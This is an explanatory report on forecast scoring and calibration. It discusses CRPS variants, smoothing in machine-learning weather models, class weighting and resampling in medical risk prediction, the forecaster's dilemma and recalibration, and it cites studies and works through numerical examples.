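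This is about the clearest evidence that the loss causes the smoothing, because the network stayed the same. The original model didn't get the extra training, but more training on squared error would hardly have sharpened it. The sharper forecast has a larger squared error. At a correlation of 0.5, full-strength features give an error of 1, compared with 0.75 for the smoothed ones. It is also still a single forecast, so it puts the storm in one place, possibly the wrong one, and attaches no probability to it.

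### How much variation the models lose

In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the smoothing for ten strong tornadoes in Oklahoma. One quantity they examined was the air pressure at the height where rising air starts to form cloud. High values mean low clouds, which favour tornadoes. They compared how much this pressure varied across the region in 24-hour forecasts and in a reconstruction of the actual weather.

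The last column below applies the σ = ρ rule to their correlations. It is only a rough guide, because the models don't forecast this pressure directly.

| Model | Main training loss | Correlation | Variation lost | Loss expected under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Absolute error | 0.924 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| FengWu, version 1 | Squared error | 0.869 | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| FengWu, version 2 | Squared error | 0.860 | 18.4% | 14.0% |
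| FuXi Weather | Absolute error | 0.882 | 1.0% | 11.8% |

Pangu-Weather and both versions of FengWu lost slightly more variation than the rule implies, and FuXi Weather lost almost none. The training loss can't explain the gap between Pangu-Weather and FuXi Weather, since both were trained on absolute error. They differ in architecture and in time step, which was 24 hours for Pangu-Weather and 6 hours for FuXi Weather. Luo and colleagues say their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training losses. The sample is also small, with ten cases from one state, and half of them fell within the training period of at least one model.

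Pangu-Weather's errors illustrate smoothing. Its 24-hour forecasts were 9 hPa too high where the true pressure was in the lowest 60% of values, and 25 hPa too low where it was in the top 10%. At 72 hours, these errors grew to 23 and 37 hPa. Yet Pangu-Weather had the lowest root-mean-square error of the four models, 38 hPa compared with 50 hPa for FuXi Weather.

Pangu-Weather was also the worst at identifying areas where the pressure was in its top quarter. Its critical success index, which divides hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, was 0.351, compared with 0.536 for FuXi Weather. Part of that gap arose because FuXi Weather's values were about 15 hPa too high on average, which pushed more points over the threshold. When Luo and colleagues added 16 hPa to every Pangu-Weather value, its index rose to 0.472. Bias can therefore make a model look good at finding extremes, and a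 low average error doesn't show that a model can find them.

A forecast that blurs a signal can still be more useful than one that misses it. For one tornado in May 2025, the physics-based Global Forecast System showed a pool of cold air a day ahead that the machine-learning models smoothed away. A week ahead, however, it showed no sign of conditions favourable to tornadoes, while the machine-learning models still showed them in blurred form.

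A model trained to produce a single forecast can give probabilities if it is run many times from slightly different starting conditions. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran GraphCast, FuXi and a third model this way, 50 times per forecast. Simple random noise worked about as well as elaborate perturbations. The resulting *ensembles*, or sets of alternative forecasts, came closer in performance to those of models trained to produce probabilities, but were still worse. The choice of model affected the results more than the kind of perturbation.

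### A score for a whole distribution

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares a forecast distribution with the value that occurred. It extends the Brier score to quantities. For each threshold z, take the forecast probability F(z) that the value will be at most z, compute the Brier score of that yes-or-no forecast, and add up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

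Here y is the outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS is strictly proper for one quantity at one place.

An ensemble of M members x₁ to x_M gives a distribution made of M equal steps, and the integral becomes

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2M²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

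In the continuous ranked probability score, the first term is the ensemble members' average error, and the second subtracts half their average distance from each other. Without the second term, every member would move to the median. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (Ephrati and Woodfield, 2025) points out that spreading the members out lowers the score through the second term, but usually raises the first term by moving them away from the outcome.

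This formula gives an ensemble too little credit for its spread, because the double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero. The flaw matters in training, where ensembles are small. With two members, these zeros make up half of all the pairs, so the ensemble gets only half the credit it should. Suppose the real temperature is normally distributed and the members are independent draws from a normal distribution with the right mean. The expected score is then best when the members' standard deviation is 38% of the correct one for two members, 79% for eight, and 96% for fifty.

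The *fair* CRPS corrects this by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M². This introduces a smaller problem, because if all members but one equal the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value without changing the score. With two members and a true temperature of 20°C, a forecast of 20°C and 200°C would get a perfect score. The *almost fair* CRPS prevents this by mixing in a little of the standard formula. With 95% fair and 5% standard, the spread that scores best for two members is only about 5% too small.

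### Training an ensemble on CRPS

To train on CRPS, developers run the network several times on the current weather, each time with different random numbers as extra input, then score the resulting ensemble and adjust the network. In the five-cell example, each member can contain one full-strength storm, in a cell that varies between members. For a large ensemble, the expected CRPS summed over the cells is then 16, lower than the 20 for forecasting no storm, so the network can reduce its loss without weakening the storm.

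*AIFS-CRPS* (2024) presents a model of this kind from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), trained with the almost fair CRPS. The model's medium-range forecasts were better than those of the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables and lead times.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's FGN, which trains with the fair version of the CRPS and only two members per forecast. Its CRPS was on average 6.5% better than that of GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to its error was close to the ideal value of 1 at all lead times; a ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. FGN's forecasts also kept their small-scale detail out to 15 days instead of blurring.

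That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss either. FGN combines four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast. Size doesn't explain all of FGN's advantage, because a version with one smaller network still beat GenCast on almost everything. GenCast's forecasts weren't blurred, although it was trained with squared error. Squared error blurs a forecast when the network must produce the finished map in one step. GenCast is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from a weather map and builds each forecast in many such steps, starting from different random noise each time.

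*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) made a more controlled comparison between CRPS-trained ensembles and generative models related to GenCast, using four simulated physical systems and matching model size and computing budget. The CRPS ensembles usually had more reliable prediction intervals, meaning that the intervals contained the true value closer to the intended share of the time. But the generative models in that comparison worked on compressed data. When they worked on the full grid, their intervals were about as reliable as those of the CRPS ensembles, but took much longer to compute. Much of the difference in reliability therefore seems to come from the compression rather than the training objective.

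Some CRPS-trained models have the opposite fault from blurring because of what the score measures. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reports that small-scale noise builds up in both diffusion models and AIFS-CRPS, which needed an ad hoc filter to suppress it.

### What scores at single points leave open

FGN and AIFS-CRPS compute the CRPS separately at every grid point and average the results. Suppose two towns share a river, and tomorrow a band of rain will bring 20 mm to both or miss both, with equal chances. Three large ensembles all give each town a 50% chance of 20 mm:

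| Ensemble | Chance of 20 mm in both towns | CRPS at each town | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet or both dry | 50% | 5 | 7.1 |
| Each town independent | 25% | 5 | 8.5 |
| Always exactly one wet | 0% | 5 | 12.9 |

Only the first of the three is right, but all three have the same CRPS. Someone who needs to know whether the river will flood would get a very different answer from each. The CRPS averaged over places is still proper but not strictly proper for the map as a whole, so an unphysical ensemble can get the best possible score.

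FGN nevertheless captured much of this joint structure. When Alet and colleagues averaged the forecasts over areas between 120 and 3,828 km wide and scored the averages, FGN beat GenCast by 8.7%. They suspect the architecture is responsible. All the randomness in a step comes from 32 numbers that affect the whole globe, so the network can't easily vary one town's rain without varying its neighbour's. The constraint may be slightly too tight, since some humidity maps contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh.

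Developers can also use a loss that scores the joint structure. The *energy score* in the table replaces the difference between two numbers with the distance between two whole maps. It is strictly proper for the map and separates the ensembles well with two towns, but it does much worse with thousands of grid points. Roordink and Hess describe it in *Scoring rule nets* as notoriously insensitive to the correlation between the quantities it scores.

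In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared such losses on smaller versions of AIFS-CRPS. They first trained three models that differed only in the loss: the almost fair CRPS at each point, an energy score for the whole globe, and energy scores for small neighbourhoods plus a weak global term. Outside the tropics, they found no noticeable difference in skill. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version was somewhat better and the global version somewhat worse.

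The fine detail of the maps depended much more on the loss. In a second set of twelve runs, the pointwise CRPS and the global energy score both constrained small-scale variation poorly. Some of the other runs used losses that split each map into a smooth background and successively finer layers, and scored each layer separately. Others used losses that compared the strength of the variation at each wavelength. Every loss that explicitly accounted for scale gave more realistic maps.

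The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the method. Pressure patterns, for instance, vary so little at small scales that errors there barely affect an unweighted loss. Adding an unweighted wavelength term helped only partly. When Lang and colleagues added rough weights for each band of wavelengths, the results looked very similar to those from the layered losses. Weight functions for probabilities work in a similar way, in that a model's errors collect where the loss has little weight. The models were coarse and the training short, and Lang and colleagues caution that larger models might need less help. ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now uses a layered loss.

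Bonev and colleagues trained FourCastNet 3 with a loss that combines the pointwise CRPS with a CRPS on the wavelengths. Its forecasts kept realistic variation at all scales for up to 60 days, with a spread close to their error. The team also designed the architecture for this purpose, so the loss explains only part of the result.

### Log score or CRPS

The log score for a quantity is the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome. An ensemble of a few members has no such density, which is one reason weather models train on CRPS. Models that output the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation, can use either score.

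Log loss and CRPS differ most when the outcome is far from the forecast. For a normal distribution, log loss grows with the square of the distance, while CRPS grows almost in proportion to it. An outcome six standard deviations from the mean instead of four adds 10 to the log loss but only 2 standard deviations to the CRPS. Log loss therefore favours a wider distribution whenever the data contain a few large misses.

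Suppose a temperature forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 1°C on 95% of days and 5°C on the other 5%, with no warning of which days those are. A developer fits a single normal distribution to the errors:

| | Standard deviation | Errors inside the 90% interval | Chance of an error above 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted with the log score | 1.48°C | 95% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Fitted with CRPS | 1.08°C | 89% | 1 in 280,000 |
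| Actual errors | | 90% | 1 in 63 |

The CRPS fit is much better for getting a reliable 90% interval but far worse for someone worried about large misses, though neither fit is any good for that.

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, found the same pattern in real forecasts. They took ensembles from a physics-based model for 11 places in central Europe and fitted formulas that turn each ensemble's mean and spread into a corrected temperature distribution. Within each comparison, they changed only the fitting score. For day-ahead forecasts at an Alpine site using a normal distribution, both fits were too wide, with too many temperatures falling near the middle. The CRPS fit was closer to calibration in the middle, but too many temperatures fell in its tails.

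The difference nearly disappeared when Gebetsberger and colleagues switched to Student's t distribution, which has an extra parameter for how heavy the tails are. Both fits also became much better calibrated. Two strictly proper scores should agree when the model can represent the true distribution. In simulations where the model used the correct distribution, the log score gave slightly more precise estimates.

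A clear gap between the two fits therefore suggests that the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, and changing the shape may help more than changing the score. A suitable shape is easier to choose for some quantities than for others. Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, consider a normal distribution a good approximation for temperature but find the choice less obvious for wind speed and rain.

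## Objectives designed for rare and extreme events

A model can forecast rare events badly and still get a good average score. Suppose a river floods on 10 of 1,000 days. A model that gives a 1% chance every day has a Brier score of 0.0099. A second model gives a 30% chance to 20 days, six of which have floods, and about 0.4% to the other 980, which include the remaining four floods. The second model is far more useful to a town on the river, but its Brier score is only 0.0017 better. If the same network also forecasts everyday rain, removing an error of four percentage points from its rain forecasts would improve its score by about as much.

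Training data also contain few examples of a rare event. Turtel and colleagues used 32 questions per training step. If every question concerned an event with a 1% chance, nearly three-quarters of the steps would contain no event, and every outcome in those steps would favour lower forecasts. Developers have tried several ways of giving rare events more influence, some of which change which forecast is optimal under the objective.

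### Class weights

The most common method multiplies the loss by a constant k whenever the event happens. If the true probability is p, and L₁(q) and L₀(q) are the losses for a forecast q when the event does and doesn't happen, the expected loss is

k · p · L₁(q) + (1 − p) · L₀(q)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the ordinary expected loss for an event with probability kp / (kp + 1 − p). Under any strictly proper rule, the best forecast is therefore

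q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The weight multiplies the odds by k. With k = 99, a true probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, becomes a forecast of 50%. Anyone who knows k can recover the true probability with

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

| True probability | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best forecast with k = 99 | 9% | 50% | 84% | 92% | 99% |

A model trained this way can still support good decisions at one threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act when the true probability is above 1%, which is when this model's forecast is above 50%. A user who weighs the two errors differently and treats the forecast as the true probability will act far too often.

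GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel any class weight a developer put on them. All rollouts for a question share one outcome, so the weight multiplies their rewards and the standard deviation equally.

*Resampling* changes the training data instead of the loss. Developers copy cases in which the event happened (oversampling), discard cases in which it didn't (undersampling), or create artificial cases by interpolating between similar real ones (SMOTE). If 1% of the original cases are events and half of the resampled cases are, the odds of an event again rise by a factor of 99.

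### Inflated risks in medicine

Medical researchers often resample their data to balance the classes, because most diseases are rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that puts every patient in the low-risk group is 99% accurate. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) argue in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that this problem comes from using accuracy with a threshold of 50%, not from the data.

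They tested this on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling. But balancing the training data inflated the predicted odds of malignancy by roughly the factor that the formula implies, which is 4.2, the ratio of benign to malignant tumours. A woman with a true risk of 20% would get a forecast of about 51%. By the study's measure of harms and benefits, selecting women for treatment with these forecasts at a threshold of 30% or more was worse than treating nobody.

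At the 50% threshold, the original model caught about 30% of the cancers, and the resampled models caught around 70%, with more false alarms. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results from the original model by lowering its threshold to 19%, and its probabilities stayed accurate.

The researchers simulated event rates of 30%, 10% and 1% and measured the *calibration intercept*, the amount that an analyst must add to the log odds of every forecast to correct the forecasts' average level. If balancing multiplies the odds according to the formula, the intercept should be about −0.8, −2.2 and −4.6 at the three rates. The medians were at or below −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5. Resampling never improved the median AUC, and undersampling often reduced it because it discards data. With 25 events among 2,500 patients, undersampling leaves only about 50 patients to learn from.

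*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh et al., 2026) found much the same with real data on 605,842 patients and a wider range of models, including neural networks and decision trees. In ten datasets with event rates from 1.9% to 34.9%, resampling left AUC about the same or slightly lower, while the Brier score typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080. One model for undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people in the data, had an AUC of 0.83 before and after undersampling. Its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.184, which is worse than the 0.038 that a constant forecast of 4% would have scored.

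It is unclear from the two studies how well recalibration repairs the damage. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, shifting the log odds corrected the average level of the forecasts almost completely, but Andersen and colleagues cite later simulations with other algorithms in which standard recalibration didn't fully work. The inverse formula assumes that the model has learned the best forecast for the weighted data, but a flexible model can memorise copied patients, and SMOTE can create patients who couldn't exist. In the diabetes data, SMOTE reduced one model's AUC from 0.84 to 0.73, a loss that can't be reversed by any correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order.

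The one possible benefit was that undersampling raised the AUC of a model predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, although another measure of how well the model ranked patients got worse. Weighting followed by recalibration may therefore sometimes be worthwhile, but developers would have to show that it improves discrimination.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only after disasters discredits even the best possible ones.

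The experiment used 10,000 simulated values of a quantity with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One-third of the variance was predictable and the rest was chance. The perfect forecaster reports the predictable part, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. The last row of the table was added for this report and calculated from the normal distribution.

| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
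|---|---|---|
| Perfect | **0.67** | 2.12 |
| Always 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |
| Always 2.06 | 5.24 | **0.14** |

The extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the largest outcomes because those outcomes were partly due to luck. Nobody could have known in advance that the luck would be good, so when the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages only 0.67 and looks too low. The problem is smaller when the quantity is easier to predict, and it disappears if luck plays almost no part.

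A forecaster who knows nothing can do better still. For a fixed forecast x, the expected squared error over outcomes above a threshold t is

E[(x − Y)² | Y > t] = (x − m)² + Var(Y | Y > t)

where m is the mean of the outcomes above t. The last term doesn't depend on x, so the best forecast is m, however unlikely such an outcome is. In the simulation, m is 2.06. In the earlier rain example, with a 10% chance of 50 mm, a score restricted to days with more than 20 mm would favour a forecast of 50 mm every day. It would still do so if the chance were one in a thousand.

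Lerch and colleagues explain that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score for a distribution forecast by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, the best forecast is the true probability density multiplied by w and rescaled. Class weighting is a special case for yes-or-no outcomes. Scoring only the cases in which the event happened is equivalent to giving those cases infinite weight relative to the others, so the best forecast is always 100%.

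An evaluator can avoid the dilemma by selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, it is fair to evaluate every day on which a forecaster gave at least a 30% chance of a flood, because those days include the false alarms.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* emphasises extremes without rewarding exaggeration. The ordinary CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds z, and the weighted version gives some thresholds more importance:

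twCRPS = ∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the value is at most z, and y is the outcome. For extreme wind, w might be 1 for speeds above 12.5 m/s and 0 below. The score stays proper because the evaluator fixes the weights before the outcome is known. The true probability gives the best expected Brier score at every z, so it also gives the best weighted total. The score also penalizes false alarms, because a forecaster who gives a high chance of winds above 12.5 m/s on a calm day scores poorly at that threshold.

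In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575 on a threshold-weighted CRPS for the largest 5% of values, where lower is better. The forecaster who always gives the overall distribution scored 0.019. The small gap between this forecaster and the perfect one suggests that emphasising the tail doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasters from poor ones. When Lerch and colleagues tested this directly, they found that weighted scores had no clear advantage over the ordinary log score at detecting the better of two forecasts.

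With zero weight below the threshold, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts that agree about strong winds get the same score even if one is badly wrong about weaker winds. Developers can avoid this in training by adding the weighted score to the ordinary CRPS.

### How the score changes the ranking of weather models

Studies have disagreed about whether machine-learning weather models forecast extremes better than physics-based ones. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the choice of score explains much of the disagreement. They compared HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, with three neural networks, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. The test covered heat, cold and wind records over land in 2022, with forecasts made one to ten days ahead.

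When squared error is computed only for cases in which a record occurred, HRES generally has the lowest error and Pangu-Weather the highest. This agrees with an earlier study led by Zhang, which concluded that physics-based models are better at forecasting records. But this score doesn't penalize false alarms, a flaw known as the forecaster's dilemma, and HRES forecasts records much more often than the other models do.

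| Model | Heat records missed | Forecast heat records that didn't occur | Heat records forecast per actual record | Wind records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Biegert and colleagues then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which counts false alarms and has its lowest expected value when the model forecasts the mean. At longer lead times the ranking reversed. HRES did considerably worse than all three neural networks, and Aurora generally did best.

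The reversed ranking isn't neutral either, because the threshold-weighted error penalises false alarms more than misses. Suppose the record is 40°C. A forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 42°C adds 4 to the threshold-weighted error, while a forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 38°C adds 12. The ordinary squared error is 16 in both cases. The mean seldom exceeds a record, so a score that favours the mean must penalise false alarms heavily. This suits networks trained on squared error but not a health service that would rather open cooling centres needlessly than miss a heatwave.

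The third approach recalibrated each model, turning its single-value forecasts into probability distributions, and then scored the part above the record. HRES no longer led consistently, and no model was best everywhere. This agrees with a separate decomposition of the threshold-weighted error, in which all four models contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration. GraphCast users may therefore gain more by issuing a heat warning when the model's forecast comes close to the record than by switching to HRES.

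These results cover only one year, and the confidence intervals assume that score errors at different places and times are independent. Heatwaves cover large areas and last for days, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The reversal between the first two scores is still convincing, because it follows from how often each model forecasts a record.

### Training for calibration in the tail

A model can be calibrated overall and still be unreliable about extremes. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call a model *tail calibrated* at a threshold if it meets two conditions:

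- The average forecast probability of exceeding the threshold equals the observed frequency.
- When the outcome does exceed the threshold, it falls evenly across the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold. A tenth of these outcomes, for instance, should fall in the top tenth of that part.

The first condition concerns how often extremes happen, and the second concerns how severe they are. Neither requires the model to predict which days will be dangerous.

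Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of model that correct the UK Met Office's three-day-ahead wind forecasts for 124 weather stations: a linear formula, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a generative network that draws 250 possible wind speeds. They set the threshold at 12.5 m/s, which about 2.5% of the training measurements exceeded. None of the three was reliably tail calibrated when trained on CRPS alone.

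They then trained the models on CRPS plus five times an extra term, which was either a direct measure of tail miscalibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the percentage improvement over training on CRPS alone, and a negative figure means the measure got worse.

| Model | Extra term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | twCRPS | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Tail miscalibration | +65 | −187 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
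| Linear formula | twCRPS | +45 | −14 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | Tail miscalibration | +2 | −16 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Neural network | twCRPS | +49 | +10 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Generative network | Tail miscalibration | +57 | −42 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Generative network | twCRPS | +49 | +1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The threshold-weighted CRPS looks like the better choice here. It reduced tail miscalibration by nearly half in all three models while barely worsening CRPS. The direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration further in two of them but worsened overall calibration. The linear model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and in absolute terms the model's tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened.

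The threshold-weighted CRPS improved by less than half a percent in every case. The predicted probabilities of strong wind became more reliable, but the models were hardly any better at predicting which days would be dangerous.

Penalising only errors in severity made the forecasts much worse on every other measure. That penalty uses only the cases in which strong wind occurred, which is the same mistake that causes the forecaster's dilemma.

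Other work suggests that the trade-off can be larger. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) trained models for the Netherlands on a weighted CRPS. Their linear models, which have few parameters to adjust, got better at extremes but clearly worse at ordinary wind speeds, even with tuned weights.

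Wessel and colleagues also trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. For the network that outputs a distribution, the copies had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably well calibrated in the tail and others severely miscalibrated. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how an objective affects extremes. Both extra terms made the copies more alike. The direct penalty helped the worst copies most and slightly harmed some that were already good, so its average gain for this network is only 2%.

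### Yes-or-no events with probabilities near 1%

Weighting thresholds only rescales the CRPS for a yes-or-no event. If the event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, a forecast probability of q makes F(z) equal to 1 − q for every z between 0 and 1, and the CRPS is the Brier score. Any weights w(z) multiply that score by a constant, so the best forecast and the relative penalties for different errors stay the same.

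The useful counterpart is a weight function over the probability scale. Beta(2,8), which Turtel and colleagues tried as a reward, weights an error at 1% only 2.4 times as heavily as one at 50%, far less than the log score does. A rule from the same family with parameters 2 and 100 would put the most weight on errors at 1%, but would barely correct a bad forecast of 60%. Adding it to the Brier score, much as Wessel and colleagues added the weighted CRPS to the ordinary one, would fix this and keep the reward strictly proper. Turtel and colleagues didn't test such a mixture.

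Tail calibration is a weak test for yes-or-no events, because they have no severity to check and a model can meet the remaining condition by forecasting the average rate for every case. A stricter test would compare forecasts of 0.5%, 1% and 2% with how often the event occurred in each group, but this requires a very large number of cases.

Some rare events are extreme values of a quantity, such as inflation above 4% or wind above 12.5 m/s. For these, developers can train a model to forecast the quantity's whole distribution and calculate the event's probability from the tail. The model can then learn more about the chance of exceeding 4% from an inflation rate of 3.9% than it could from a "no" label, which doesn't record how close inflation came. This advantage depends on the tail having the right shape, and the approach doesn't help with coups or ceasefires, which have no obvious underlying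 quantity.

There is little direct evidence on yes-or-no events this rare. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested average event rates only down to 1% and called for tests at lower rates, and the rarest event in Andersen and colleagues' data had a rate of 1.9%. Both studies examined resampling rather than weights in the loss, and neither involved language models. The odds formula should hold for a language model that has learned the best forecast. But with a weight of 99, one surprising outcome would move the model 99 times as far as it would without the weight, unless the training software limits the update. These studies don't show whether reinforcement learning would remain stable.

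## What the errors mean for people who use the probabilities

The manager of a riverside warehouse can move her stock upstairs for $1,000. If she leaves it and the river floods, she loses $50,000. Moving it pays when the chance of a flood is above 2%, because the expected loss from leaving it is then more than $1,000.

Suppose a model forecasts a 0.5% risk on a day when the true risk is 3%. Someone who relies on the forecast leaves her stock where it is, with an expected loss of $1,500, which is $500 more than moving it would have cost.

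A proper scoring rule averages such losses over users with many different thresholds, so a model can score well overall and still perform poorly at her threshold. Suppose the river is high on 100 days, and the true flood risk is 3% on 80 of them and 40% on the other 20. The table shows average miscalibration penalties, so lower is better.

| Model | Forecast when the risk is 3% | Forecast when the risk is 40% | Brier penalty | Log penalty | Manager's expected cost per day |
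|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 40% | **0.0005** | 0.023 | $1,400 |
| B | 3% | 50% | 0.0020 | **0.004** | **$1,000** |

Model A has the better Brier score, but it costs the manager $400 a day more than Model B. Model B's ten-point error doesn't matter to her, because she moves the stock whether the forecast is 40% or 50%. The log score gives more weight to low thresholds and ranks Model B higher, as she would. Model A is the better choice for someone with a threshold of 45%.

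### What recalibration can repair

To recalibrate a model, an analyst compares its past forecasts with the outcomes, preferably on cases not used in training, and fits a curve that converts forecast probabilities into observed frequencies. Recalibration methods differ mainly in how flexible the curve is.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log odds of every forecast by the same number. Dividing by 1.58 turns the bold storm forecaster's 90% into 80% and her 10% into 20%. A forecast of 50% stays at 50%, so the method can't correct a model that assigns too high a probability to every kind of event.

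*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped logistic curve with two parameters, which can both shift and stretch the forecasts. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this curve suits underconfident probabilities but fits overconfident ones poorly and makes a calibrated model worse. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, while correcting overconfidence requires the opposite shape. An analyst can avoid the problem by applying the curve to the log odds instead of the probabilities. *Beta calibration* adds a third parameter, so it can correct the two ends of the scale differently.

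*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher forecast should never get a lower corrected probability. If events forecast at 3% happened 5% of the time, and an equally large group forecast at 4% happened 4% of the time, the method gives both groups 4.5%. Because it assumes so little, it needs more data, especially for rare events, where each step of the fitted curve may depend on a handful of outcomes.

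All these methods use only the stated probability. If floods follow 3% of the model's 0.5% forecasts, recalibration changes those forecasts to 3%. The manager then moves her stock, and her expected cost on each of those days falls from $1,500 to $1,000. But suppose the true risk was 0.2% on half of those days and 5.8% on the rest. If the model could tell them apart, she could move the stock only on the riskier days, and her average cost would fall to $550. Recalibration can't save her that extra $450, whether the model never found the relevant evidence or training erased the distinction, as can happen under standard GRPO.

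Weather services routinely recalibrate their forecasts. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, applied the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's existing correction software to the single-forecast version of ECMWF's neural network AIFS. The software subtracts each grid point's average error over the previous 30 days. It then converts the forecast into probabilities of exceeding various thresholds, sorts these probabilities into seven bins and adjusts them to the recent observed frequencies.

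The researchers checked the results against 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks. In some cases, the corrected forecasts were as accurate as uncorrected ones issued more than a day later. Correcting forecasts from physics-based models produced similar gains.

Some biases remained. The software treats a gridded reconstruction of the weather as the truth, but that reconstruction is itself biased relative to station measurements. The remaining bias also varied with lead time. Trotta and colleagues suggest that the 30-day record may be too old for long forecasts, because nobody can check a ten-day forecast until ten days after it is issued.

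### What averaging can repair

Averaging several forecasts reduces noise, but it leaves any error that they share. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier scores, but the ECE of all five trained copies rose slightly, from 0.0568 to 0.0602 for the Brier-trained copy. Increases this small could be due to chance, but there is no sign that taking the median improved calibration.

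The benefit also shrinks if the noise in the answers is correlated. If each of n answers has noise with variance v, and the correlation between any two is r, the noise in their average has variance

v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors in a model's answers have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five answers reduces the variance by 40%, and averaging more can't reduce it by more than half. Combining different models usually helps more than combining repeated answers from one model. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a group more than a stronger one whose errors resemble the others'. Turtel and colleagues suggest combining models trained with different rewards, though they haven't tested this.

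The best model may depend on how its forecasts are used. A model with little bias but more noise may suit someone who can average many forecasts. Someone who acts on single forecasts may prefer less noise, and a user who only wants to rank cases by risk should care most about information.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that a simple mean of probabilities can waste information. In its example, a patient has an MRI scan and a blood test, and two calibrated doctors each look at one of the results. Both results are reassuring, and the doctor who sees the scan gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy. If the tests provide separate evidence, the patient is more likely to be healthy than either doctor thinks, but the mean of their probabilities can't be higher than both.

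Suppose storms come on half of all days, and two services each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each service forecasts either an 80% or a 20% chance of a storm, and each is calibrated.

| Forecasts | Share of days | Average forecast | Actual frequency of storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

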